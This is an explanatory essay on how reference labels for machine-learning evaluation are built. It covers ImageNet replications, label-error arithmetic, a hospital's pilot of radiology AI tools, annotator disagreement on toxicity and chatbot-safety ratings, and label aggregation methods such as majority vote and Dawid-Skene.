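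Two lines of fieldwork by the sociologist Jaton support the claim that people work labels out as they go. Jaton studied how computer scientists build reference datasets for image processing, and uses "ground-truthing" to mean defining a problem together with the inputs and desired outputs that will count as solving it. In a later study, which Högberg and colleagues summarize, Jaton followed the making of a benchmark for personalized cancer immunotherapy. Its accuracy was somewhat contested, but researchers kept using it because no other working benchmark existed for the task.

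In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) studied labeling teams that included subject experts. They describe three patterns, which they call principled, iterative and improvisational design. Roughly, a team may settle its labels in advance, revise them in rounds, or invent them along the way. They found the names and meanings of labels "malleable, changeable, and negotiable". In Sofia, by contrast, the scheme arrived by email and nobody negotiated anything. This is likely because a specialist has the standing to tell a data scientist that a category makes no sense, while a freelancer paid by the picture has little to gain from doing so.

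Once a dataset is public, its makers lose control of how others use it. Högberg and colleagues cite a study of open MRI data whose undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. A model's performance fell by 47% when the researchers applied it to newly collected scans. *How to Build Less Biased Algorithms*, in Issues in Science and Technology, includes a reply to an essay by Jaton calling for scholars to examine how people use a ground truth from case to case as well as how they built it.

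### Rebuilding ImageNet

Researchers rarely build the same dataset twice, so we can rarely see how much these decisions matter. ImageNet, a large collection of photos labeled by the object they show, is an exception. It was the main benchmark for image classification through the 2010s. The researchers who built it collected candidate photos from Flickr and other sites, then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to pick out the photos that showed a given object. The researchers kept the photos that a convincing majority had picked. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. They could accept or reject a photo, but the researchers had chosen the categories and decided how much agreement was enough.

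In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could. They took new photos from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48 with nearly the original instructions. At least ten workers saw each photo, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. They then tested existing models on 10,000 of the new photos. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

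They also drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates. One matched the selection frequencies of the original photos, one contained only photos with a frequency of at least 0.7, and one contained the ten photos selected most often for each object. The researchers checked all three by hand and removed wrong labels.

| Rule for choosing photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
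|---|---|---|
| Match the original's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most selected per object | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Average scores on the three sets of correctly labeled photos differed by as much as 14 points. That is about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks the team tested, excluding AlexNet (2012) and its close equivalents. The models ranked in nearly the same order on each set, so the choice of test set would make little difference to someone picking the best classifier, but it could greatly change their estimate of how often that classifier would be right.

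The 11.8-point drop was puzzling because that test set was supposed to match the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of it to the small number of workers per photo. They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that land heads each time, the two piles look identical, but another ten flips would show the difference. Similarly, most candidate photos on Flickr were less clear than ImageNet's, so a high selection frequency among ten workers was often due to chance.

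In a simplified model, the true selection frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution in the raw pool and a Beta$(\alpha+1, \beta)$ distribution in ImageNet. With $n$ workers per photo, the rebuilt set is a mixture of the two, in which the share that follows ImageNet's distribution is

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, ten workers give 71% and forty give 91%. The rest is distributed like the unfiltered pool.

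Engstrom and colleagues then showed each photo to 40 workers. The original photos had an average selection frequency of 85.2%, and the supposedly matched ones 80.7%. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of what they took as the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction makes the models look less fragile than the first study suggested. It also means that relying on ten workers' verdicts per photo had moved the score by about eight points.

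### The arithmetic of an imperfect reference

The ImageNet photos in these tests had correct labels. A short calculation for the case where some labels are wrong shows why, in the simulations described earlier, shared errors raised the score and independent errors usually lowered it.

Take a task with two classes. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, $r$ the share of reference labels that are correct, and $c$ the share of cases that both get wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers must agree. The model therefore matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, and its apparent accuracy is

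$$A = a + r - 1 + 2c.$$

If the errors are independent, then $c = (1-a)(1-r)$ and the formula becomes

$$A = ar + (1-a)(1-r).$$

The equations in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) give the same result when the error rates are equal for the two classes. With more than two classes, independent errors lower the score further, because two wrong answers can differ from each other.

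The table shows four invented models scored against labels that are 90% correct.

| Model | True accuracy | Both wrong | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the labels' errors | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Makes most of the labels' errors and some others | 85% | 8% | 91% |
| Copies the labels, errors included | 90% | 10% | 100% |

A perfect model ranks third of four, behind one that is wrong in 15% of cases. Anyone choosing by score would pick the model that copies the labels. Foody simulated a more extreme case, in which a classifier no better than a coin toss shared every error in reference labels that were 70% correct. By the formula above, its apparent accuracy is 80%.

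If the errors are independent and $r$ is known, the true accuracy can be recovered:

$$a = \frac{A - (1 - r)}{2r - 1}.$$

When $r$ is 90%, an apparent accuracy of 82% corresponds to a true accuracy of 90%. If more than half the labels are correct, a model whose errors are independent of the label errors can't score above $r$ except by chance. So if experts agree that about one label in ten is wrong and a model matches 97% of the labels, it has probably learned some of the labeling errors.

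Independence is hard to count on, because developers usually draw the training set and the test set from the same batch of labels. Suppose the annotators tend to overlook a certain kind of faint shadow. A model trained on their labels will learn to ignore it, and will score higher on the test set for doing so. Random slips cause less of this problem, since a model can't easily predict them.

### Five tools in one hospital

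Relabeling cases with a hospital's own staff weakens the link between a model's errors and errors in the labels. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes this happening in the radiology department of a large US hospital, where managers, most of them practicing radiologists, were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. The researchers followed the managers from January to November 2019, sitting in on 31 evaluation meetings and holding 22 interviews.

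The managers first considered the published scores, which were high, and the credentials of the people who produced the labels. Then they ran pilot studies, for which they had to produce their own reference labels.

| Tool | Source of the developers' labels | Reported score | Source of the hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | Average of three pediatric radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two pediatric radiologists |
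| Chest X-ray triage | Four radiologists | 0.85–0.97, by disease | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Brain tumor outlines | One of four experts, with a neuroradiologist's approval | 0.79–0.91, by region | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | Biopsies | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | Biopsies or a one-year follow-up | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist |

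The scores are AUCs, except for brain tumors, where the score is a comparable measure suited to outlines. All five tools did worse in the pilots than the managers had expected. When one of the brain tumor outlines appeared on screen, a manager complained, "It takes half the scalp with it."

That outline was plainly wrong, but in other disagreements it was harder to tell whether the model or the label was at fault. The third model in the table of invented models scored 91% against its developers' labels. If a hospital had different experts relabel the same cases, and their labels were also 90% correct but had errors unrelated to the model's, the same model's score would fall to 78%. One of the managers suspected something like this with the bone age tool, and asked whether his colleagues had learned a different standard from the one in the training data. Bone age has several accepted standards,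 and radiologists at the hospital didn't all use the same one.

According to the study, the mammogram tool's developers had used biopsies to establish whether a patient had breast cancer, while the hospital checked the tool mainly against one radiologist's opinion, adding biopsies and three-month follow-ups where it had them. When the radiologist's opinion is the reference, a tool that correctly finds a cancer the radiologist missed is marked wrong. A manager involved in the pilot said that the model was wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others.

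Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointing results by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Know-what is the verdict itself, such as "malignant", and can be recorded in a label. Know-how is the practice by which an expert reaches a verdict and judges how far to trust it. A radiologist compares a scan with the patient's earlier ones, reads the medical history, orders another kind of scan or calls a colleague. The managers discovered that the experts who read mammograms for the developers had not looked at earlier images, because the developers wanted people and software to work from the same information. Radiologists consider it malpractice to skip earlier images in ordinary practice. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images and no clinical history.

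This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to separate from others. The brain tumor tool was trained on clean research images, and the hospital's messier scans would have hurt its performance even with perfect labels. The managers were also judging software that might take over part of their own specialty, and they turned to the limits of the labels only after the pilots had gone badly. The evidence about the labels themselves is stronger. When the managers looked at one of their own reference outlines on screen, they found fault with it too and described quite different ways they would have drawn it. The outline met the department's standard protocol, so one manager wondered whether the protocol itself was any good.

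The hospital's managers also used their authority to reclassify an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" for the chest tool, which changed how many patients the software sent to the front of the queue. They eventually continued with the chest, bone age and brain tumor tools but did not reach a decision on the two breast cancer tools. They accepted false alarms from the chest tool because a radiologist would still read every scan. They also thought their existing way of measuring brain tumors was so poor that "almost anything would be an improvement".

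Uncertain expert labels remained a problem despite these tools. Högberg and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI in dermatology indicating that ambiguous annotation can lead evaluators to overestimate accuracy and put patients at risk.

### Are expert labels good enough?

An engineer might object that reference labels are the best representation of the facts anyone has, and that calling them constructed adds little. Högberg and colleagues answer that anyone who goes through the steps of making a dataset will find points at which another choice would have led to different labels. That is true, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are equally good. The crater catalog's rule was a sensible choice, since a pair of images dates a crater far more reliably than its appearance does. The engineer's objection is strong when everyone agrees on what the fact is and only the evidence is imperfect,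 but weak for the face dataset, where people would disagree about the categories.

Högberg and colleagues reject another defense, which treats the expert as a reliable instrument, either an oracle who is always right or a sensor that records without judging. They object that experts vary, and the hospital's experience supports them. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases. Still, experts who vary can be useful, just as a thermometer that is a little off in either direction is useful if you take several readings. An error that all the experts share, as described earlier, is a greater danger than variation.

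The third objection is that more data, or more kinds of data, would solve the problem. Högberg and colleagues reply that no amount of data removes the choices behind a dataset. The arithmetic suggests a more mixed answer. Suppose a model is 95% accurate, the labels are 90% correct and the errors are independent. The expected score is 86%. A test of 1,000 cases will usually land within about two points of that, and a test of 100,000 within about a fifth of a point. The larger test estimates the 86% more precisely, but the model's actual accuracy is still 95%. More labels for each case can help, as they did when Engstrom and colleagues went from ten workers to forty, but only with errors that differ from one worker to the next. A new kind of evidence helps more if it can show that the first kind was wrong.

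### Labels that can be checked

A biopsy is evidence of this sort, since a pathologist examines the tissue itself and can overrule everyone who read the scan. Long-term follow-up can also settle a case, though a manager at the hospital pointed out that it takes at least a year to learn whether an apparently healthy patient had cancer. Both are expensive, so the hospital instead used a radiologist's opinion for most of its breast cancer cases. Biopsies also have the selective labels problem, because doctors order them only when they already suspect cancer.

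Mathematics allows a stricter check. A program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so no panel of experts has to vote on whether the argument holds. An evaluator can score a model's proofs this way without any reference answers. People still choose which theorems go into the test. They also have to make sure that each formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because the checker would accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

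Lebovitz and colleagues note that further testing could do little to settle some labels, such as a child's bone age or the exact edge of a brain tumor. The hospital's reference for bone age was the average of two radiologists' opinions, and its reference for the tumor's edge was one neuroradiologist's drawing.

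## Do labels depend on who the annotators are?

A biopsy can show that a radiologist's label is wrong, but no laboratory test shows whether a joke is hateful or a chatbot's reply is unsafe, so reference labels for such items record the annotators' judgments. If people with different backgrounds judge the same items differently, different annotators would produce different labels, and the same model would have a different measured accuracy. Researchers use the term "human label variation" for differences between people's labels that are not simply mistakes.

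### Who flags a comment as toxic

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five chose the same rating for only 15% of comments.

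The 85% figure includes small disagreements, such as one person choosing "slightly toxic" while four choose "not at all". If each annotator independently picked the most common rating 70% of the time, about 83% of comments would draw some disagreement. The team also deliberately collected divisive comments. It scored candidates with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and took half of the sample from the score range where pilot annotators had agreed least. Wide disagreement was much rarer, with 7.5% of comments having ratings about as spread out as four "not at all" and one "extremely toxic", or more so.

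The team then modeled which annotators were more likely to flag a comment, meaning to rate it at least "moderately toxic". The results are odds ratios, each holding the annotator's other characteristics constant. As an illustration, the last column converts each odds ratio into a percentage of comments flagged, using an invented rate of 30% for the comparison group.

| Annotator | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share flagged |
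|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 31% |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

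Religion and personal experience mattered more than race or gender. Annotators answered the questions about experience after the rating task, which may have influenced their answers, so those figures should be read with some caution. The comments also covered every sort of topic, so if a group were much more sensitive to one kind of comment and much less sensitive to another, the overall odds ratio would hide both effects.

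### Beliefs about what is racist

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, avoided this by separating the kinds of content. They asked 641 US annotators to rate the same 15 posts. Five had anti-Black content, five were in African American English (varieties of English common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing but no anti-Black content or African American English. The annotators also filled in questionnaires, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment toward minorities.

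Annotators who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between people in those ratings. For the posts in African American English, the scale had a correlation of 0.09 with ratings of racism, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and no significant correlation with ratings of offensiveness.

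Race itself had weaker effects. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White annotators rated them 3.59. Ratings for African American English did not differ significantly between the two groups, although the team had expected White annotators to give higher ratings.

The −0.57 comes partly from overlap between the posts and the questionnaire. One of the five posts says that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and people who believe that are unlikely to call the post racist. But a dataset of hateful posts will contain many statements that some annotators agree with, so the same overlap would occur in ordinary labeling.

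With only five posts of each kind, the results could also depend heavily on which posts were chosen. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post. Those with higher racist-belief scores again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and this time conservative annotators rated African American English as both more offensive and more racist. For anti-Black posts, scores from the Perspective API classifier correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with ratings from people low on it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

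### Judging whether a chatbot is safe

Most labeling projects collect three to five labels per item, too few to compare groups on a single item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports far more labels per item for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Annotators in India and the United States gave 60 to 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations. For another 350 conversations, 104 US annotators, recruited from several racial and age groups, each rated every one.

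Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analyzed these ratings in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. They begin with an exchange in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of 23 Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White annotators.

Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. For example, the team estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. That estimate rests on very few people, since only 24 annotators, women and men combined, were in that racial category. Age had a clearer effect, with about 35% fewer "safe" ratings for each step up in generation, although one chart's caption gives the opposite direction.

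*GRASP* (2023) presents a way to test whether patterns of agreement and disagreement among groups of annotators could be due to chance. It compares agreement within and across groups, then randomly shuffles annotators between groups to see how often a pattern as strong appears. In two datasets of subjective labels, disagreement was still systematically associated with some combinations of demographic characteristics.

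The sharpest contrast in DICES is between experts and annotators, not between demographic groups. For the 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues also had labels from the company's safety experts, who write the guidelines for annotators. The expert label differed from the annotators' majority label in 34% of cases. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, even though a single "yes" among 16 safety questions was enough to make an annotator's overall verdict "unsafe". In the other 4% the expert said safe and the majority said unsafe. Choosing between expert and public labels may therefore change the reference labels more than adjusting the racial mix of the annotators.

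### Countries and moral values

Comparisons within one country may miss larger differences between countries. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English-language comments from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4. Average ratings were lowest in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries (0.80) and highest in the Arab countries (1.19). Giving half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the gaps between regions but didn't close them.

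Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, far more than differences between countries (2.9%) or regions (0.7%). All the participants were fluent in English, which probably made the countries look more alike than they are.

The 39.5% covers every lasting difference between people, including both their moral values and how readily they use the top of a rating scale. The team measured moral values separately with a questionnaire. People who scored one point above their country's average on "Care", or concern about harm to others, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For "Purity", an aversion to bodily and spiritual contamination, the difference was 0.05 points. Both effects are statistically significant but small, so most of the variation between individuals remains unexplained. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was larger, at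 0.27, but with only 21 countries it was too uncertain to be significant.

### Group averages and individual people

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern in group averages also holds for the individuals in the groups. Suppose that annotators in group A flag 44% of comments on average and those in group B flag 38%, and that the standard deviation between individuals in each group is 15 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the six-point gap is about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

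Now try to guess how often one particular person flags comments. If you ignore the groups and guess 41% for everyone, your typical error is 15.3 points. If you use the person's group average, it is 15.0 points. Group membership explains

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 15^2} = 3.8\%$$

of the variation, where 3 is each group's distance from the overall average. A random member of B flags more than a random member of A about 39% of the time.

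Even when groups differ strongly, many individuals don't fit their group's pattern. For the lynching exchange, guessing "unsafe" for each Black annotator and the opposite for each White one would be right for 32 of the 48 people, compared with 25 if the guess were "unsafe" for everyone.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic information helps a model predict individuals' labels. They trained a model on labels from 5,002 of the annotators in Kumar and colleagues' study, with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. For women, the F1 score (averaged over toxic and non-toxic comments) was 62.23 without the group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups.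 No difference was significant for any group.

This result is narrow because the model had already learned from each person's own labels, which probably reflect much of what their background could add. Orlikowski and colleagues mention that Gordon and colleagues (2022) did find a benefit from group information, but over a model that predicted only the combined label. They also suggest that demographics would help more if the comments were about the groups in question.

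Kumar and colleagues got a similar result when they adjusted Perspective API's threshold for flagging a comment. Setting a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while setting one for each person improved it by 86%. Some of the advantage of personal thresholds could come from fitting chance patterns, since each person rated only 20 comments, but the difference is large.

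Group averages still matter when recruiting annotators, even if group membership poorly predicts how any one person will label. In the invented example, replacing annotators from group B with annotators from group A would raise the share of flagged comments by six points. When opinion is closely divided, a shift of that size can also change the majority label.

### The item, the task and the annotator

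Annotators also disagree for reasons unrelated to their identities. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, groups the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the item, the task or the annotator.

Annotators may disagree because an item is ambiguous or lacks the context needed to understand it. A sarcastic reply can look like an insult to anyone who hasn't seen the post it answers. Instructions may also be vague, and a finer rating scale leaves more room to differ than a yes-or-no question. Fatigue and the order of the items affect the answers too. Annotators differ in personality, moral values and group membership, but they also make careless mistakes, and some rush to earn more.

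The design of the task can add a lot of noise to labels. In DICES, a conversation was labeled unsafe if an annotator answered "yes" to any question about it, and annotators answered 16 questions about some conversations and 24 about others. Suppose an annotator wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions about safe conversations. That annotator would label 15% of those conversations unsafe with 16 questions and 21% with 24.

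Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic causes of disagreement from random ones, because a model can learn only the systematic ones. Causes can also combine. For example, different groups may read an ambiguous post differently, so that its wording and the annotators' backgrounds both cause the disagreement.

### Asking the same person twice

One way to separate lasting opinions from random slips is to give people the same items again after they have had time to forget their answers. Suppose two annotators disagree on 30% of comments, and each contradicts their own earlier answer on 25%. Two people with identical opinions who slipped that often would also disagree with each other on 25%. Their settled opinions therefore need to differ on only about 10% of comments to produce the 30%. If each contradicted themselves on only 5%, their opinions would have to differ on about 28%. (This assumes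 a yes-or-no question and slips that are independent and equally likely on every comment.)

According to Xu and Jurgens, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Studies that ask each person only once can't measure how much of the disagreement they find comes from this inconsistency. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere disagreement from noise in their data.

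An overall tendency to flag more or fewer comments is easier to detect because random slips largely average out over many items, so the group differences described above can be real even if individual labels are unreliable. Consistency is limited evidence, though, since an annotator may repeat a wrong answer after misunderstanding the instructions, or change an answer after thinking about it more carefully.

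### Sexism labels in three Arabic dialects

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), a study of sexism labels, includes such a repeat test. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and one woman, labeled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. They disagreed on 34.1% of comments.

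When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so an average pair disagreed on about 23% of comments. On 96 comments that the researchers repeated in later sessions, annotators contradicted themselves only 6.6% of the time. Adjusting for this inconsistency as before, an average pair had different settled opinions on about 19% of comments. This estimate is rough because few comments were repeated and annotators may have remembered some of them, but it suggests that most of the disagreement was not noise.

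It is much harder to tell whether labels depend on annotators' national background. By majority vote, the Moroccan annotators labeled 49.2% of the Moroccan comments sexist, and the Egyptian annotators labeled 34.5% of the Egyptian ones. Since each group saw only comments in its own dialect, the gap could come from the annotators or from the comments. The three Moroccans all labeled the same comments, but individually they labeled between 33% and 55% of them sexist, a wider gap than the one between the two countries. All the annotators got at least 95% of the clear-cut test items right, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the annotators set different thresholds for calling something sexist.

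The way the researchers chose annotators may have hidden some variation in the labels. In a first pilot, they required only that annotators live in the country, and some annotators' labels differed markedly from the rest. They then also required annotators to be citizens born there. This makes sense if the aim is to record how people raised in a community judge its comments, but it excludes immigrants, who also read and write comments.

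OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with two of the Moroccan annotators on 83% to 85% of test comments and with the third, who used the "sexist" label least, on 73%. Its accuracy would therefore differ by about ten points depending on whose labels were used as the reference.

Many of the model's errors on the full test set involved religion. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that the model had wrongly flagged and that two smaller models, trained on the annotators' labels, had classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as telling women that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labeled 23 of the 35 "not sexist". Bazaid and Zubiaga can't tell whether the model is biased against religious content or applies a different view of gender roles. They plan to have annotators from each country label comments from the other two, which would help separate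 the effect of the annotators from that of the comments.

### Which tasks show strong identity effects

Annotators' identity seems to matter most when an item concerns their own group or a group they hold strong beliefs about. The lynching exchange and the anti-Black posts are the clearest cases. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite Goyal and colleagues (2022), who found that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others do. For the anti-Black posts, annotators' beliefs about race predicted their labels better than their own race did, so a dataset that records only demographics leaves out the more informative variable.

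Differences between groups are mostly modest when annotators label toxicity or offensiveness in general, and they often disappear on less socially charged tasks. Orlikowski and colleagues report that Biester and colleagues (2022) found no significant differences between men's and women's labels on four tasks. Xu and Jurgens say that demographics don't consistently explain labels on tasks such as word similarity, sentiment and natural language inference. They also cite an exception, a study that found gender differences in a task about grammar.

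Annotators can disagree even when their identities have little effect on their labels. In natural language inference, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators who could choose several labels chose just one in 83% of responses, but often chose different labels from one another. They disagreed even about some items on which all the original annotators had agreed.

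## What happens to a score when annotators disagree?

The accuracy formula needs one reference label per item. When annotators disagree, the people building the dataset have to turn several labels into one, a step called aggregation. The method they choose can change a model's score and sometimes its rank.

### Majority vote

The usual method is to take the most common label. Suppose 30% of a pool of annotators find a comment toxic and 70% don't, and a researcher draws five of them at random. The comment gets the label "toxic" if at least three of the five belong to the 30%, which has a probability of

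$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k} = 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 \approx 16\%.$$

The table shows what happens if every comment in a test set splits 70 to 30 and a model always gives the majority's answer.

| Annotators per comment | Minority view sets the label | Model's accuracy | People who agree with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 78% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% | 70% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% | 70% |
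| 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | almost 100% | 70% |

Adding annotators pushes the score toward 100%, but three people in ten still disagree with each of the model's outputs. If the same people disagree every time, a model that matched their views perfectly would score close to zero against the majority labels from a hundred annotators.

The same arithmetic is the standard argument for majority voting. If a comment has a right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong 30% of the time, the majority of five annotators is wrong only 16% of the time, and the majority of a hundred is almost never wrong. The calculation is the same whether the 30% are mistakes or differing opinions, so you can't tell from the vote counts alone whether voting has removed errors or overridden the views of a group of people.

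### How well majority labels match the annotators

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how closely majority labels matched the labels of the individual people who produced them. They used eight yes-or-no tasks from three datasets, covering hate speech, positive sentiment and six emotions. For each annotator they computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

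$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotator and the majority label agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often the annotator answers yes and how often the majority label is yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. For sentiment, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481.

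An annotator can agree with the majority on most items and still have a low kappa. Suppose the majority label marks 20 of 1,000 comments as expressing disgust, and one annotator marks 40, including 8 of those 20. The two agree on 95.6% of comments, yet kappa is only 0.25, because they disagree about most of the comments that either of them marked, which are the ones a disgust detector is supposed to find. The reported kappas are probably somewhat too high, though, because each annotator's own label counts toward the majority and the three datasets average only three or four labels per item.

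The sentiment dataset also recorded annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or political affiliation. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, about 0.26. The team acknowledges that some of the low individual scores could also come from careless labeling.

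A majority label can also represent experts poorly. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. No radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight them differently. They originally wanted to estimate patients' "true response" from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their model later became a standard tool for labels from crowd workers.

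The model assumes that each item has one true label $z$, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix like the one for the tumor model earlier, giving the probability of each answer for each true label. The main assumption, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets it out, is that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. For answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$ from $M$ annotators, the probability of each possible true label is then

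$$P(z \mid y_1, \dots, y_M) \propto P(z)\prod_{j=1}^{M} P_j(y_j \mid z).$$

Nobody knows the confusion matrices in advance, so the method estimates them together with the labels:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the guesses to estimate that person's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
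4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The result works as a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out. In a two-class task, an annotator who is right with probability $a$ whatever the true label gets a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The weight is 2.2 for an annotator who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time. If one 90% annotator calls a comment toxic and two 60% annotators call it harmless, the weights favor "toxic" by 2.2 to 0.8. If the two labels were equally likely beforehand, the comment has an 80% chance of being toxic.

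This is an improvement when the less reliable annotators really are making mistakes. But the method has no correct labels to check against, so it estimates reliability from how well annotators agree with one another. People who consistently apply a different standard therefore look unreliable.

Take the pool in which 30% of annotators have a broader idea of toxicity. Suppose the fitted model credits everyone with catching 95% of truly toxic comments. It also estimates that annotators from the majority wrongly flag 5% of harmless comments, and those from the minority 40%. Now five people label a comment. Three from the minority flag it, and two from the majority don't. The odds that it is toxic, if both labels were equally likely to begin with, are

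$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.40}\right)^3 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^2 \approx 0.04.$$

The Dawid-Skene model therefore labels the comment harmless with about 96% confidence, even though three of the five people who read it voted otherwise. Under majority vote, the minority would have decided this comment's label. The model instead treats their standard as an error rate and corrects for it.

Xu and Jurgens point out that models of this family treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators and don't allow for ambiguous items. The independence assumption is also doubtful when annotators share a background or political outlook, since their answers will then agree for reasons other than the truth. Some later versions relax the assumption of a single truth. For example, NUTMEG (Ivey and colleagues, 2025), which Xu and Jurgens describe, estimates separate labels for different demographic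 groups.

### When the ranking changes

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is best might not care whether all the scores are a little off. In the ImageNet experiments described earlier, models kept nearly the same order on every test set, but only the choice of photos varied and all the labels were correct. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski, 2016) kept the images fixed and varied the labels.

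In one study, researchers scored four detectors on each of four image-detection tasks: finding object boundaries in photographs, cracks in the ground, landslides, and blood vessels in the retina. They compared each detector's output with individual annotators' markings and with several combinations of those markings. In three of the four tasks, the detectors' ranking depended on which reference they used.

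Thirteen people marked the cracks in an aerial image of a landslide in the French Alps, and all thirteen agreed on only 0.7% of the pixels that any of them had marked. When a pixel counted as a crack if half of the annotators had marked it, one detector came first and another second. When three-quarters had to have marked it, the two swapped places, and the new ranking matched none of the thirteen obtained by using each annotator's marks alone. In the blood vessel task, one detector came second, third or last depending on which reference it was scored against.

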